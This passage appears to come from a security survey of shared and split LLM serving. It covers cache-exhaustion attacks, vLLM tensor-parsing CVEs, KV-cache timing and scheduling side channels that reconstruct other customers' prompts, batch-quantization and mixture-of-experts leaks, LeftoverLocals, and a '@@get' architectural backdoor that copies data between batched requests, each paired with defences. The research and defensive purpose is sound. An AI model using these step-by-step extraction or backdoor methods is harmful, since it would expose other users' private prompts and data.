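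On Qwen3-8B, the average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds. On Gemma3-12B, it rose from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds, more than a 700-fold increase. The attacks took 180 and 302 requests respectively, and each cost less than a dollar at the prices Wang and colleagues assumed. These tests used a single graphics card. Spreading the model over four cards instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and eight cards provided enough memory to defeat an attack of the same strength.

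The attack used ordinary text, but a split service running on the same software would have the same scheduler. The split service might be cheaper to overload. A long grid of features fills the cache as a long prompt does, but a server that doesn't count prompt tokens for embeddings may not charge for it.

The most direct remedy is to limit how much of the cache one customer can use. Wang and colleagues warn that limiting each account's request rate only slows down an attacker who has several accounts, so the cache limit has to apply to the person or company behind them. It also has to be low enough that one customer can't fill the cache, but a limit that low may leave memory idle when few people are using the service. Lowering the maximum answer length and letting small requests go ahead of one that doesn't fit also help. Scheduling that strongly favors fairness can keep honest customers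 with long documents from being served.

Quotas can also fail when they add up to more than the service can handle. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) used simulated servers to test LiteLLM, a gateway that distributes requests among several model servers. Each of two customers could make 15 requests a minute, but the main group of servers could take only 12 in total. After one customer sent 14 requests, all within their quota, the gateway sent the other customer's single request to a server in Europe instead of the United States. For a customer who has promised to keep data in one country, this change could be worse than a delay.

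### Flaws in the code that reads features

A malformed tensor can do damage before it reaches the model. The vLLM flaw mentioned at the start involved sparse tensors, which store only the nonzero numbers and their positions. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, PyTorch 2.8.0, the library vLLM uses to handle tensors, turned off the checks on those positions by default. When vLLM expanded a customer's tensor to full size, an invalid position could make it write outside the memory set aside for the tensor.

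Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Red Hat describes the vulnerable interface as open to people without an account, although its score assumes that the attacker has basic access. Any customer of a paid service has that access, so the difference matters little there. A crash would cut off everyone on the server. An attacker who managed to run their own code might be able to read other customers' requests, change their answers and copy the weights of f₂ directly.

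The first repair, in version 0.11.1, only switched embedding inputs off by default and left the faulty code in place, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. That protected operators who didn't use the feature, but a split service has to turn it on. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check, and the incomplete repair later received its own vulnerability number. More flaws followed in 2026.

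| Flaw | Published | Affected vLLM versions | What a request could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | November 2025 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | Crash the server and potentially run code | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-56340 | June 2026 | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0, with embeddings enabled | Crash the server and potentially corrupt its memory | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-55514 | July 2026 | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | Shut down the server on certain models | 7.1 |
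| CVE-2026-73557 | August 2026 | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0, with embeddings enabled | Get an invalid tensor past the new check | Medium |

OSV's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) covers the incomplete repair. The July flaw needed no malformed data. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), any authorized user could trigger it by sending embeddings without text to a model that uses M-RoPE, a way of encoding positions in text, images and video. The August flaw was in the repair. *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes it to a program-wide setting that let simultaneous requests interfere with one another's checks.

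Together, these flaws affected every release from 0.10.2 until 0.26.0, though some of those releases were affected only when running models that use M-RoPE. An operator who enabled embeddings and installed each update promptly could still have been exposed for months.

llama.cpp, another open-source program for running language models, has had similar problems. It can pass part of the computation to a second machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes a missing check on the tensors that this machine receives. The missing check let anyone who could connect to the machine read and write its memory and run code on it. The developers fixed the flaw in version b8492. NVD's *CVE-2026-78147* records a separate flaw in the same function.

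### Checking a tensor before using it

A provider can avoid much of this risk by accepting only one simple format. vLLM receives embeddings as encoded PyTorch tensors, a general format with many options that a split service doesn't need. A provider that supplies the client software could instead require a plain list of 16-bit numbers. If each token has 4,096 features, a request for n tokens must contain exactly n × 8,192 bytes, and the server can reject a request of any other size before interpreting it.

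The server should check the size of each dimension in a submitted tensor as well as the number of dimensions. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS with incorrect shape of multimodal embedding inputs* describes a crash caused by tensors with the right number of dimensions but the wrong size. The flaw affected models that process images or other media, even those not meant to accept embeddings.

Size limits have to apply to the expanded tensor, because a sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM's *Security* guide describes a check that now runs before the server sets aside any memory. The default limit is 2 gibibytes, enough for about 262,000 tokens in the example above. A service that accepts at most 8,000 tokens could lower it to about 66 megabytes.

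Checking tensors doesn't help if a customer can bypass the checks. vLLM's access key protects only some of the server's web addresses. A customer can use others without a key to run requests, pause the service or update the model's weights. The guide therefore recommends placing the server behind a proxy that exposes only the addresses customers need.

Next, the provider can check the feature values. It can reject infinities and values that aren't numbers, then record the normal range of each feature on real inputs and reject anything far outside it. This range check would catch the feature of minus one million from the first section, but not an adversarial change of 0.003 or a real cat's features sent in place of a dog's. Customers who add noise for privacy will exceed the normal range more often, so the provider would have to widen the limits for them.

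A provider could require a zero-knowledge proof that f₁ produced the features, much as ZORRO makes customers prove that they checked their updates. The customer would have to generate a new proof for every request, which could take far longer than running f₁. The server would still accept the features of an adversarial picture, because f₁ did produce them.

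## Finding other customers' prompts through shared caches

If customers share a KV cache, one customer can learn from a fast reply that another recently sent the same text. Checking every tensor does not prevent this. The attacker also doesn't need to capture anyone's features, which feature inversion requires.

### Why a repeated beginning gets a faster answer

In each of its blocks, a language model computes a key and a value for every token. These are lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens, and they depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 500 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same. With prefix caching, a server that still has them in its KV cache can start work at token 501. The match has to begin at the first token, so the cache for "Translate this letter" cannot be reused for "Please translate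 this letter".

vLLM stores keys and values in chunks of 16 tokens. It finds matches by computing a short code, called a hash, for each chunk:

h₀ = H(first 16 tokens)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next 16 tokens)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so two prompts have the same hash for a chunk only if they match from the start through the end of that chunk. SGLang, another open-source engine, arranges prompts in a tree and can match them one token at a time.

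The server must process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of its answer, so reusing a cached beginning shortens the wait for that token. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured this on a 7-billion-parameter model with a 2,119-token shared beginning. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

### From a fast answer to a stolen sentence

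Suppose a server takes 30 milliseconds to start answering, plus half a millisecond for every token it has to process. A customer can find out whether anyone has recently sent the server a particular 400-token contract by sending the contract once and timing the answer. The answer starts after about 30 milliseconds if the contract was in the cache, and after 230 if it wasn't.

Recovering unknown text takes longer. Suppose the customer already knows that someone's prompt begins "Draft a letter dismissing", and the server can match single tokens. They try different continuations:

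| Guess | New tokens to process | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter dismissing the | 1 | 30.5 ms |
| Draft a letter dismissing our | 1 | 30.5 ms |
| Draft a letter dismissing my | 0 | 30.0 ms |

The next word is "my", and the customer moves on to the one after it. Ordinary variation in response times can easily hide a half-millisecond difference, so they time each guess ten times and compare it with ten timings of a prompt they know is new. If the right token turns up on the sixth guess on average, each token takes 6 × 20 = 120 requests, and a 20-token sentence takes 2,400.

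The server also caches the attacker's guesses, which makes repeated timing harder. A wrong guess is slow the first time and fast the second. To time it again, the attacker has to push it out of the cache by sending unrelated prompts, which also removes the victim's text. Repeated timing therefore works better on text that an application keeps sending, such as a system prompt. For a message sent only once, the attacker gets roughly one useful timing per guess.

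Matching in chunks of 16 tokens also helps protect the victim, because the attacker has to guess 16 unknown tokens at once. Addagada puts the number of possibilities at about 10⁸³ for a vocabulary of 152,000. But many business prompts come from a template that the attacker can see, where only an account number or a diagnosis is unknown. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, and checking a specific number takes one request, whatever the chunk size.

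### How well the attacks work

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used repeated timing to steal system prompts from a chatbot they had built on SGLang. They trained a model on similar prompts to suggest likely next tokens. With a single timing, they recognized 88 percent of cache hits and mistook 10 percent of misses for hits. With ten, the figures were 99 and 0.3 percent.

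The attack had a success rate of 89 percent and used about 111 requests per recovered token. That is 5.57 guesses at 20 timings each, so the figure appears to leave out the requests that cleared the cache between timings. Despite the high success rate, the attack recovered an average of only about 12 tokens per prompt from the better half of 200 prompts. It stopped trying to recover a token after 80 guesses. Its longest recovery was 81 tokens, which took 10,260 requests. The attacker was on the same local network and could make the chatbot resend its system prompt at any time.

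Identifying a known document was much easier. Song and colleagues built an application that summarized documents using DeepSeek's commercial service, then tried to identify which of 200 documents another user had uploaded. They sent each document once and took an answer within two seconds as a sign that it had been uploaded. This test identified 89 percent of the uploaded documents and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. The documents were 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, enough for the delay on an uncached document to be noticeable over the internet. A law firm's rival could use such a test to learn which company's filings the firm was reading.

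*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids noisy timing by using the order of the replies instead. Its attack, PromptPeek, exploits a scheduling rule in SGLang that gives priority to the waiting request with the longest cached beginning. The attacker sends a batch of guesses with dummy requests before and after it, and the dummies all end in the same unlikely token. Once the server has processed the first dummies, the remaining dummies match the cache for one more token than a wrong guess does, so wrong guesses go to the back of the queue. A correct guess keeps its place among the dummies.

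On one A100 graphics card running Llama2-13B, PromptPeek recovered all or part of a prompt 95 percent of the time with no prior knowledge. It recovered the whole prompt for 899 of 1,000 simple instructions, but for only 56 of 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace, which contained emojis, typos and odd layouts. It needed an average of 126 to 212 guesses per token, not counting the dummies. A few rare tokens account for much of that average. Over 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but the start of "Frankish" took 4,093.

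Attackers who knew the prompt's template needed far fewer guesses. In one example, the template was a health prompt with blanks for sex, age, weight and height, and the attacker recovered all four after 60 guesses. PromptPeek became less effective with more than 200 simulated users because their prompts pushed the victim's out of memory. Together, these users sent fewer than one request per second.

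PromptPeek may no longer work on a standard installation. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reviewed the main serving engines and found that all of them, including SGLang, now admit requests in order of arrival by default. An operator who switches on the longest-match rule would bring the weakness back.

In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked prompts with a known structure, one field at a time. According to Addagada, they recovered the disease in 62 percent of medical prompts but the description of symptoms in only 13.5 percent. They also attacked semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them to anyone who asks a similar question, and recovered 43 to 100 percent of legal queries, depending on the area of law. The timing signal from a semantic cache is very clear, because a stored answer arrives in milliseconds and a new one can take seconds.

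### What commercial services do now

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services. Using 250 samples per test, they checked whether response times for prompts that should have been in the cache differed from those for new prompts by more than chance. Later papers report that the study found caching in eight services and caches shared between users in seven. Caching was harder to detect when the prompts or their matching beginnings were short.

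*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers then restricted sharing to a single account, such as one company or project. In tests for *CacheProbe* in November and December 2025, Fahey (2026) opened separate accounts with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no sharing between accounts at any of the three.

Cache sharing between users reappeared when Fahey sent the same requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to providers under its own account. Each provider therefore treats all of those users as one customer. Fahey didn't need to measure time on Groq, because its replies include the number of tokens read from the cache. Every such reply showed that one OpenRouter user's cached prompt had been reused for another. On Fireworks, timing revealed the sharing, and on OpenAI only 4.8 percent of requests showed any. The sharing stopped when users supplied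 their own provider keys. Fahey tested one model per provider, and OpenRouter may have changed its setup since then.

Isolating caches by account therefore protects users only if everyone sharing an account trusts one another. The resellers that spread copying requests over thousands of accounts mixed those requests with other customers' traffic, and those customers may have shared caches with strangers. The document application that Song and colleagues built would also remain vulnerable, because all of its users' requests go through one developer's account.

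### When other traffic drowns out the signal

Most of these attacks ran on machines with little other traffic. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured the timing signal on a vLLM server that real people were using, then added more traffic. The study divided the average time difference between uncached and cached requests by the normal variation in those times. This ratio was 0.78 with the ordinary traffic alone and fell to 0.21 when two programs also sent requests continuously. Adding four or eight programs made no further difference that the study could detect.

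The chance that a randomly chosen uncached request takes longer than a randomly chosen cached one was 65 percent with ordinary traffic. At worst it fell to 53 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected by chance, but it rose back to 57 percent when background requests overlapped every measurement.

An attacker can make up for some of this by repeating the test. If one pair of timings gives the right answer with probability p, a majority vote over k pairs succeeds with probability

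P(k) = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i above k/2

Abu Bakar's pairs came out in the right order 79 percent of the time with ordinary traffic and 63 percent with two background programs running. Using nine pairs would raise accuracy to about 98 percent with ordinary traffic and 80 percent with the background programs, where reaching 95 percent would take about 37 pairs. These estimates assume that errors are independent. The attacker would also have to clear the cache between pairs, and the victim's text would have to return to it each time.

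Recovering a long, one-off message token by token from a busy vLLM server therefore looks impractical with this kind of timing. Abu Bakar does not treat traffic as a defence, and an attacker could wait until the server is quiet. The server accepted at most 4,096 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about documents like those Song and colleagues tested, where a hit saved far more time. The drop also appeared on a two-machine vLLM setup, but two trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

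### Defences and what they give up

The simplest defence gives each customer a separate cache. vLLM does this with a salt, a secret value added to the first hash:

h₀ = H(salt, first 16 tokens)

The first hash of a prompt includes the customer's salt, and every later hash depends on the first, so the hashes of two customers with different salts never match, even when their prompts are identical. Each customer can still reuse cached results from their own earlier prompts.

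How much separate caches slow a service depends on how often customers send the same text. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model. In one set of multi-turn chats, users could reuse 31 percent of tokens from their own history and 9 percent from other people's. In a set of standardized task prompts, they could reuse 63 percent from other people's history and none from their own.

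SafeKV tries to preserve cache sharing where it is harmless. Every new chunk starts out private. Simple rules look for things like phone numbers and email addresses, a small model checks for less obvious personal details, and a larger one handles uncertain cases. The system shares a chunk only after it passes these checks, and makes it private again if the pattern of requests starts to look like an attack. Personal details that the checks miss still leak, and a confidential document with no personal data might pass every check.

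*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leak's strength depends on the length of the text, the model's size, the load and the hardware, so a provider needn't restrict sharing equally everywhere. Their system records who created each chunk. It lets another customer reuse the chunk once, then flags it and cuts later matches short. This blocks an attacker who needs many guesses, but the first match is enough to confirm a known document.

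KVGov, Addagada's system, uses salts but can start them partway through a prompt. Customers share the cache for a common template and have separate caches from the point where their private text begins. Someone has to decide where that point is. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93 percent of the benefit of full sharing with a 2,000-token template and 119 private tokens, but only 63 percent with a 1,500-token template. Addagada calculated these figures from measured response times and tested security in simulations.

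*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence that keeps the whole cache shared among customers and detects attempts to guess their prompts. An attacker who is working out a secret has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, which ordinary users rarely do. Once a sensitive beginning has received too many new continuations, the server delays the whole reply so that it looks uncached, while the graphics card continues to process other requests. In tests on three models, the defence reduced the success of three published attacks to nearly that of chance.

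| Defence | What an attacker can still learn | Lost speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per customer | Nothing about other accounts, but prompts from the same account stay exposed | First token up to 38.9% later |
| SafeKV | Whether someone sent text that the detectors passed as harmless | Up to 40.6% less added delay than separate caches |
| CacheSolidarity | The first match with another customer's text | Later reuse of flagged text |
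| KVGov with partial sharing | Whether someone used a shared template | An estimated 7% of the caching benefit with a long template |
| Mirage | The result of the first few guesses | Slower replies for sensitive text under heavy guessing |

Song and colleagues suggested a fix with less overhead: sharing cache entries only when at least K more tokens match. Raising K from one to four cut the share of tokens recovered from 91.5 to 49 percent and roughly doubled the requests per token, so the fix slows attackers but doesn't stop them.

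### Why hiding the fast reply may not be enough

Mirage delays the reply to the request that matched the cache, but Sun and Xiao showed in *Where the Savings Go* (November 2026) that other requests can still reveal the match.

A server works through its queue in steps, each limited to a set number of tokens, such as 2,048. If a cache match removes 1,024 tokens of work, the requests behind it move forward. In one test, each of the 16 requests waiting behind such a match finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

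An attacker can therefore place their own requests, which Sun and Xiao call listeners, behind a guess and ignore the reply to the guess. Suppose the guess is 16 tokens long. The attacker pads the guess and the first listener with random text so that together they need exactly 2,048 tokens of work if the guess is in the cache. In that case, both finish in the same step. If the guess isn't in the cache, they need 2,064 tokens, and the listener has to wait about 150 milliseconds for the next step, which is long enough to measure.

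Sun and Xiao score such tests by their advantage, the share of matches detected minus the share of non-matches mistaken for matches. The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a test that is always right. On an idle vLLM server, four requests gave an advantage of at least 0.985.

On a busier server, the attacker sends a burst of 20 to 176 short requests and counts the steps in which they finish. With real traffic patterns at up to half the server's capacity, this method detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. Timing the reply to the guess itself gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity. This agrees with Abu Bakar's finding that traffic hides the direct signal, but traffic barely affected detection using the short requests.

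Random delays would have to be very large to hide the shift. Cutting the listeners' advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply. KVGov can also add random noise of about 20 milliseconds, but most listener tests stayed above 0.98. The listeners read CacheSolidarity's first match with an advantage of about 0.98, and its flags nearly as well.

The paper also proves a limit that applies to any such design. Suppose the provider allows an advantage of at most ε, and k other customers have sent or stored some text. A customer's average benefit from sharing that text is then at most

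R × k × ε

where R is the largest benefit possible. If sharing could save at most one second, ten others had the text and ε were 0.01, the average saving could be no more than a tenth of a second. At ε = 0, customers gain nothing from one another's text and only the provider saves computing time. The proof covers customers within ordinary rate limits and assumes that the victim's later requests don't themselves depend on the content of the answers. Sun and Xiao advise providers to use a separate salt for every group of users who trust one another, and to let resellers and application developers draw finer boundaries within their accounts.

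The attack can test whether a known text is in the cache, but it cannot reconstruct an unknown one. Even a very accurate test produces many false alarms when matches are rare. By Sun and Xiao's conservative estimate, a positive result would be right at least 62 percent of the time if one candidate in 100 were in the cache, but perhaps only 14 percent of the time if one in 1,000 were. The experiments were run in a laboratory with up to four server instances.

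Large commercial services seem to behave differently. In *Isonomy*, later that month, Sun and Xiao sent either a very long or a very short prompt to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini. They couldn't tell which they had sent from the timing of other requests made just after. The estimated advantage was about zero for all three, with upper limits of 0.019 to 0.037. If a long prompt has no visible effect on other requests, a cache hit shouldn't either. Sun and Xiao tested only one small model from each company, and the result can't be extended to services that run on a few machines.

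Where this holds, delaying only the matching replies may be enough. The Isonomy system shares one cache among everyone but holds each matching reply until it would have been ready without the match, including any wait on a different machine. Direct timing tests then gave an attacker an advantage of at most 0.07. One version kept 98.4 percent of the throughput of full sharing, compared with 94.5 percent for a separate cache per account. It also isolates individual requests, which would protect users behind a gateway.

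### A cache behind the cut point

None of these attacks or audits used a split model, so what follows is an inference from how the caches work. It applies only to language models, since an image classifier has no growing text to store keys and values for.

The server of a split language model would keep keys and values for its own layers. It could reuse them when two prompts have the same beginning, because those prompts produce the same first rows of z. An attacker with a copy of f₁ could run a guessed text through it, send the resulting features to the server and time the reply. The guess would have to be exactly right, as it would if the server received text instead of features.

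The server never receives the tokens, so it would have to hash the features instead. This works reliably with plain embeddings, because every customer takes the same numbers from the same table. If the model is split at a deeper layer, two phones may round their results differently, and a difference in the last digit changes the hash. This might accidentally prevent most cache sharing between customers with different devices. If the provider rounded the features to improve reuse, it would also bring back the leak. Adding fresh privacy noise to each request prevents matches, even between a customer's own requests, so caching no longer helps.

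Variation in upload time would add noise too. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, Addagada's 2,119-token prompt becomes about 17 megabytes of features, which take 1.4 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If that time varied by even slightly less than a tenth, the variation would hide the 117 milliseconds saved by the cache. An attacker could avoid much of this noise by renting a machine near the server and starting the timer when the upload ends.

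Because these uploads are large, the provider may be tempted to let a device send a short hash first and skip uploading features that the server already has. With a shared cache, the server's response to the hash would show any customer whether the text was already cached, without the customer having to measure response times.

Services that return raw numbers, such as encoders and U-shaped services, may also reveal cache hits through the numbers themselves. Gu and colleagues list ten replies from an OpenAI encoder to the same text. The two fastest contained identical numbers, which differed slightly from those in the other eight. The cause could be the cache or a different machine. If it is the cache, delaying replies wouldn't hide the difference.

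SafeKV's detectors need readable text, and KVGov depends on locating where the private part of a prompt begins, which is hard to do from features. Using a separate salt for each customer requires neither. It would probably slow a split service only slightly if the customers are companies such as banks and hospitals, whose prompts mostly repeat their own instructions and documents. A provider with only a few servers has more reason to use separate salts than a large provider does, because its machines would resemble those on which the listeners succeeded.

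## Leaks between requests processed on the same hardware

Separate caches stop one customer's stored text from speeding up another's reply, but the server may still process both customers' requests together, which is called batching. Batching saves money because a graphics card can read a layer's weights from memory once and apply them to several requests. *LLM-42* (2026) measured 845 tokens per second on a server running ten requests and 931 on one running eleven. Each request ran at about 85 tokens per second in both cases, so adding the eleventh barely slowed the others.

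Batching customers' requests together shouldn't affect anyone's results. A layer multiplies a grid of features Z by its weights W, and each row of the result depends only on the same row of Z. If one customer's tokens fill rows 1 to 100 and another's fill rows 101 to 150, neither customer's tokens affect the other's rows of the result.

Small differences in a request's output still appear when the batch changes, because a graphics card may add numbers in a different order and rounding makes the order matter. These differences depend mainly on the batch's size and layout, so they reveal little about what other customers wrote. A provider can remove them with little added delay. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the layout around a protected request so that its output is identical whatever else is in the batch. This added 0.5 to 0.8 percent to the delay with four requests per batch. The more serious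 leaks occur when the content of one request changes the result of another.

### One scale for the whole batch

Many servers round features to 8-bit numbers to save time and memory, which is called quantization. In a common version, the server finds the largest and smallest features and divides the range between them into 255 equal steps of size

α = (max − min) / 255

If it calculates α from the whole batch, one customer's features affect how it rounds everyone else's.

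*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reads another user's text while the model is generating it. The attacker's and victim's requests shared a batch of two, and the attacker saw only the log-probability of the most likely next token in their own reply. Using their own copy of the model, the attacker paired the same text with different candidates for the victim's token, trying one after another until the log-probability matched the observed value to within a millionth.

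In 88 of 100 runs with SmolLM2-135M, the attack finished within four hours and recovered every token, trying an average of 985 candidates per token. This model and the two others tested are very small. In a larger batch, the attacker could fill every place but one with copies of their own request. Commercial services may be harder to attack because their log-probabilities vary even when the prompt is the same. Foerster and colleagues sent one prompt 20 times through OpenRouter and got noticeably different values.

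The attack was less useful against image classifiers. With ResNet-18, it identified the victim's exact picture in all 20 trials when that picture was among the attacker's 10,000 images of digits. Otherwise, the attacker named the right digit only 14 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The fix is to calculate a separate scale for each token, which adds little or no overhead. This method is usually more accurate and can be faster on a graphics card. But Foerster and colleagues found that a single scale was the default in one of vLLM's 8-bit modes and in the general-purpose libraries ONNX Runtime and PyTorch.

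Splitting the model makes this kind of spying harder if f₂ is secret, because the attacker can't test candidates on their own computer and a surrogate wouldn't match f₂ closely enough. But splitting could make sabotage easier. Suppose all features lie between −10 and 10, so each rounding step is about 0.08. If a malicious customer sends a feature of minus one million, the step grows to about 3,900 and all the other customers' features round to the same number. Nobody has tested this on a split service. Language models usually rescale each token's features before a large multiplication, which would limit the damage, but many image classifiers don't. A range check on incoming features would stop the attack.

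### Competing for places in an expert

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its large layers with several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A component called the router scores how well each token suits each expert. In token-choice routing, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for it. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes the K tokens with the highest scores in the batch, where

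K = γ × B × L / N

With 32 requests of 40 tokens each, eight experts and an average of one expert per token, each expert has 160 places. Each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, and a token that no expert takes skips the layer. Whether one customer's token gets a place therefore depends on the other customers' tokens.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, turned this competition into a way to steal a prompt one token at a time:

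1. The attacker writes a request containing the part of the victim's prompt that they already know, followed by a guess at the next token.
2. They fill the rest of the batch with text that suits one expert, leaving a single place for which the guess and the victim's token compete.
3. They run the batch twice, once with their guess ahead of the victim's prompt and once behind it.

If the guess is right, the two tokens' scores tie and the place goes to whichever token comes first, so the attacker's own output changes between the two runs. A wrong guess gives the tokens different scores, and their order makes no difference.

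The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages and used up to about 100 queries per token on average, but each message was a common English word spelled out in letters, so there were only 27 possible tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the same method would need well over 100,000 queries per token, though a language model could suggest likely guesses first. An attacker who only wants to confirm a complete prompt needs two queries.

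The attacker also needed unusual access. They knew the model's weights, chose the position of every request in the batch and could make the victim's prompt appear in it repeatedly. The target was the first two blocks of Mixtral, a public model, with expert-choice routing added and some internal numbers rounded to create ties. The attacker interpreted the outputs by comparing them with the results of different routes through the experts. There are up to 2¹⁶ routes through two blocks and 2²⁵⁶ through 32. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems at present.

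Most current text generators don't use expert-choice routing, the vulnerable method. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes token-choice as the mainstream method. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains that expert-choice requires comparing a token with later ones, which don't exist yet when a model writes one token at a time. Expert-choice may return in diffusion language models, which work on many tokens at once. In *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), 20 to 32 percent of tokens were not chosen by any competing expert in the first expert-choice layer, though a shared expert still processed them.

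With token-choice routing, an attacker can still crowd out other customers' tokens and make their answers worse if the experts have limited capacity, as Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in 2024. The choice of experts also leaves traces in the hardware. *MoEcho* (2025) used such traces to infer private data, but the attacker had to run their own programs on the victim's physical server.

A provider can avoid the competition between customers' tokens by using token-choice routing without a fixed limit, but keeping the experts evenly loaded then takes extra work. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes another option, in which a token goes to an expert whenever its score exceeds a preset cutoff, so other customers' tokens have no effect.

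Splitting the model would make one step of the prompt-stealing attack easier. Yona and colleagues had to search for text that the router would send to a particular expert, whereas a customer who sends features could choose suitable numbers directly. The customer would need to know the router's weights, though, and these are secret if the router is in f₂.

### Models altered to mix requests

Someone who can change the model before the provider installs it can deliberately build in a leak between requests. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added a few operations to the first layer of a language model. The altered model behaves normally until a prompt starts with a trigger such as "@@get", then copies data between requests in the same batch.

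| Attack | What happens to the victim | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| Get | The attacker receives a copy of the victim's answer | Always, once triggered |
| Set | The victim receives the attacker's answer | Always, once triggered |
| Steer | The model's internal features shift so that the answer repeats the prompt, refuses to help or threatens to report the victim | 88 to 100% in the best layer, depending on the model and goal |

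An attacker normally can't choose which customer shares their batch, so these attacks are better suited to eavesdropping on strangers than to targeting one company. An ordinary customer also can't alter the provider's model. Küchler and colleagues see the main danger in models that third parties convert or fine-tune and then share on public sites. An attacker could publish an altered model, wait for a provider to host it, and then open an account with that provider.

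Their defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, examines the model's operations before anyone uses the model. It numbers the customers in a batch and labels each value with the smallest and largest numbers among the customers whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends only on customer 3 is labelled (3, 3), and combining it with a value from customer 5 gives (3, 5). If any output's label contains two different numbers, the model may mix requests.

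Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269, none of which appeared deliberate. The leaks came from the batch-wide scale used in quantization. The checker neither proved the remaining 1,050 files safe nor found leaks in them. Each check took less than 30 minutes and needs repeating only if the model changes. However, a proof covers only one input size, and a backdoor could activate at another, so the provider has to check every version it runs.

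Splitting doesn't remove this risk, because an attacker can put the backdoor in f₂. Splitting could also make the trigger harder to spot, since the attacker could send features that correspond to no text. A provider that designed and trained f₂ itself faces less risk than one that downloaded it.

### Data left behind in memory

Requests that run one after another can leak data too. Graphics cards have a small, fast area called local memory, where a program keeps numbers it uses repeatedly. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that some cards didn't clear this memory between programs. An attacker's program could run just after a victim's and copy whatever remained.

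On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each copy captured about 5.5 megabytes, for a total of 181 megabytes for one question to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker used leaked weights to identify the public model, then looked for the 4-kilobyte vector that enters the last layer, multiplied it by the public weights and read off the victim's next token. The stolen text had a few repeated, missing or wrong words but was easy to understand. To simplify the demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf had replaced one of the victim's multiplication routines with their own.

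The flaw affected cards and chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that theirs were not affected. Apple fixed its newer processors, and Qualcomm and Imagination released updates. AMD offers an optional mode that stops programs from running in parallel and clears memory between them. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, this mode is off by default and slows the card more when more programs would otherwise have shared the card. A second flaw exposed data left in the card's main memory. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* lists fixes for it and says that products using ROCm, the company's computing software, are probably unaffected.

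A customer who can only send features can't run the listening program. If they found a way to run it, the damage would depend on how the model is split. If f₂ is secret, they couldn't turn the vector entering its last layer into a word. In a U-shaped service they could, because they already hold the last layers. With either split, they might capture pieces of f₂'s weights and another customer's z, which they still need for feature inversion.

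A similar failure in 2026 needed no special program. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) summarizes a report by Cloudflare, which runs models for paying customers. From August 27 to September 9, 155 replies from one model contained text from other customers' requests. The model accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the cards that processed them had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this but expected its serving software, SGLang, to reject longer prompts with an error. The software also reused cache memory without clearing it, which is common because clearing takes time. A security researcher found the leak, and Cloudflare fixed it.

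Splitting the model wouldn't prevent this kind of leak, because the KV cache for f₂ would be on the provider's server. It would make long prompts more conspicuous, though. At 8,192 bytes per token, 681,280 tokens come to about 5.6 gigabytes of features, which vLLM would reject under its default size limit.

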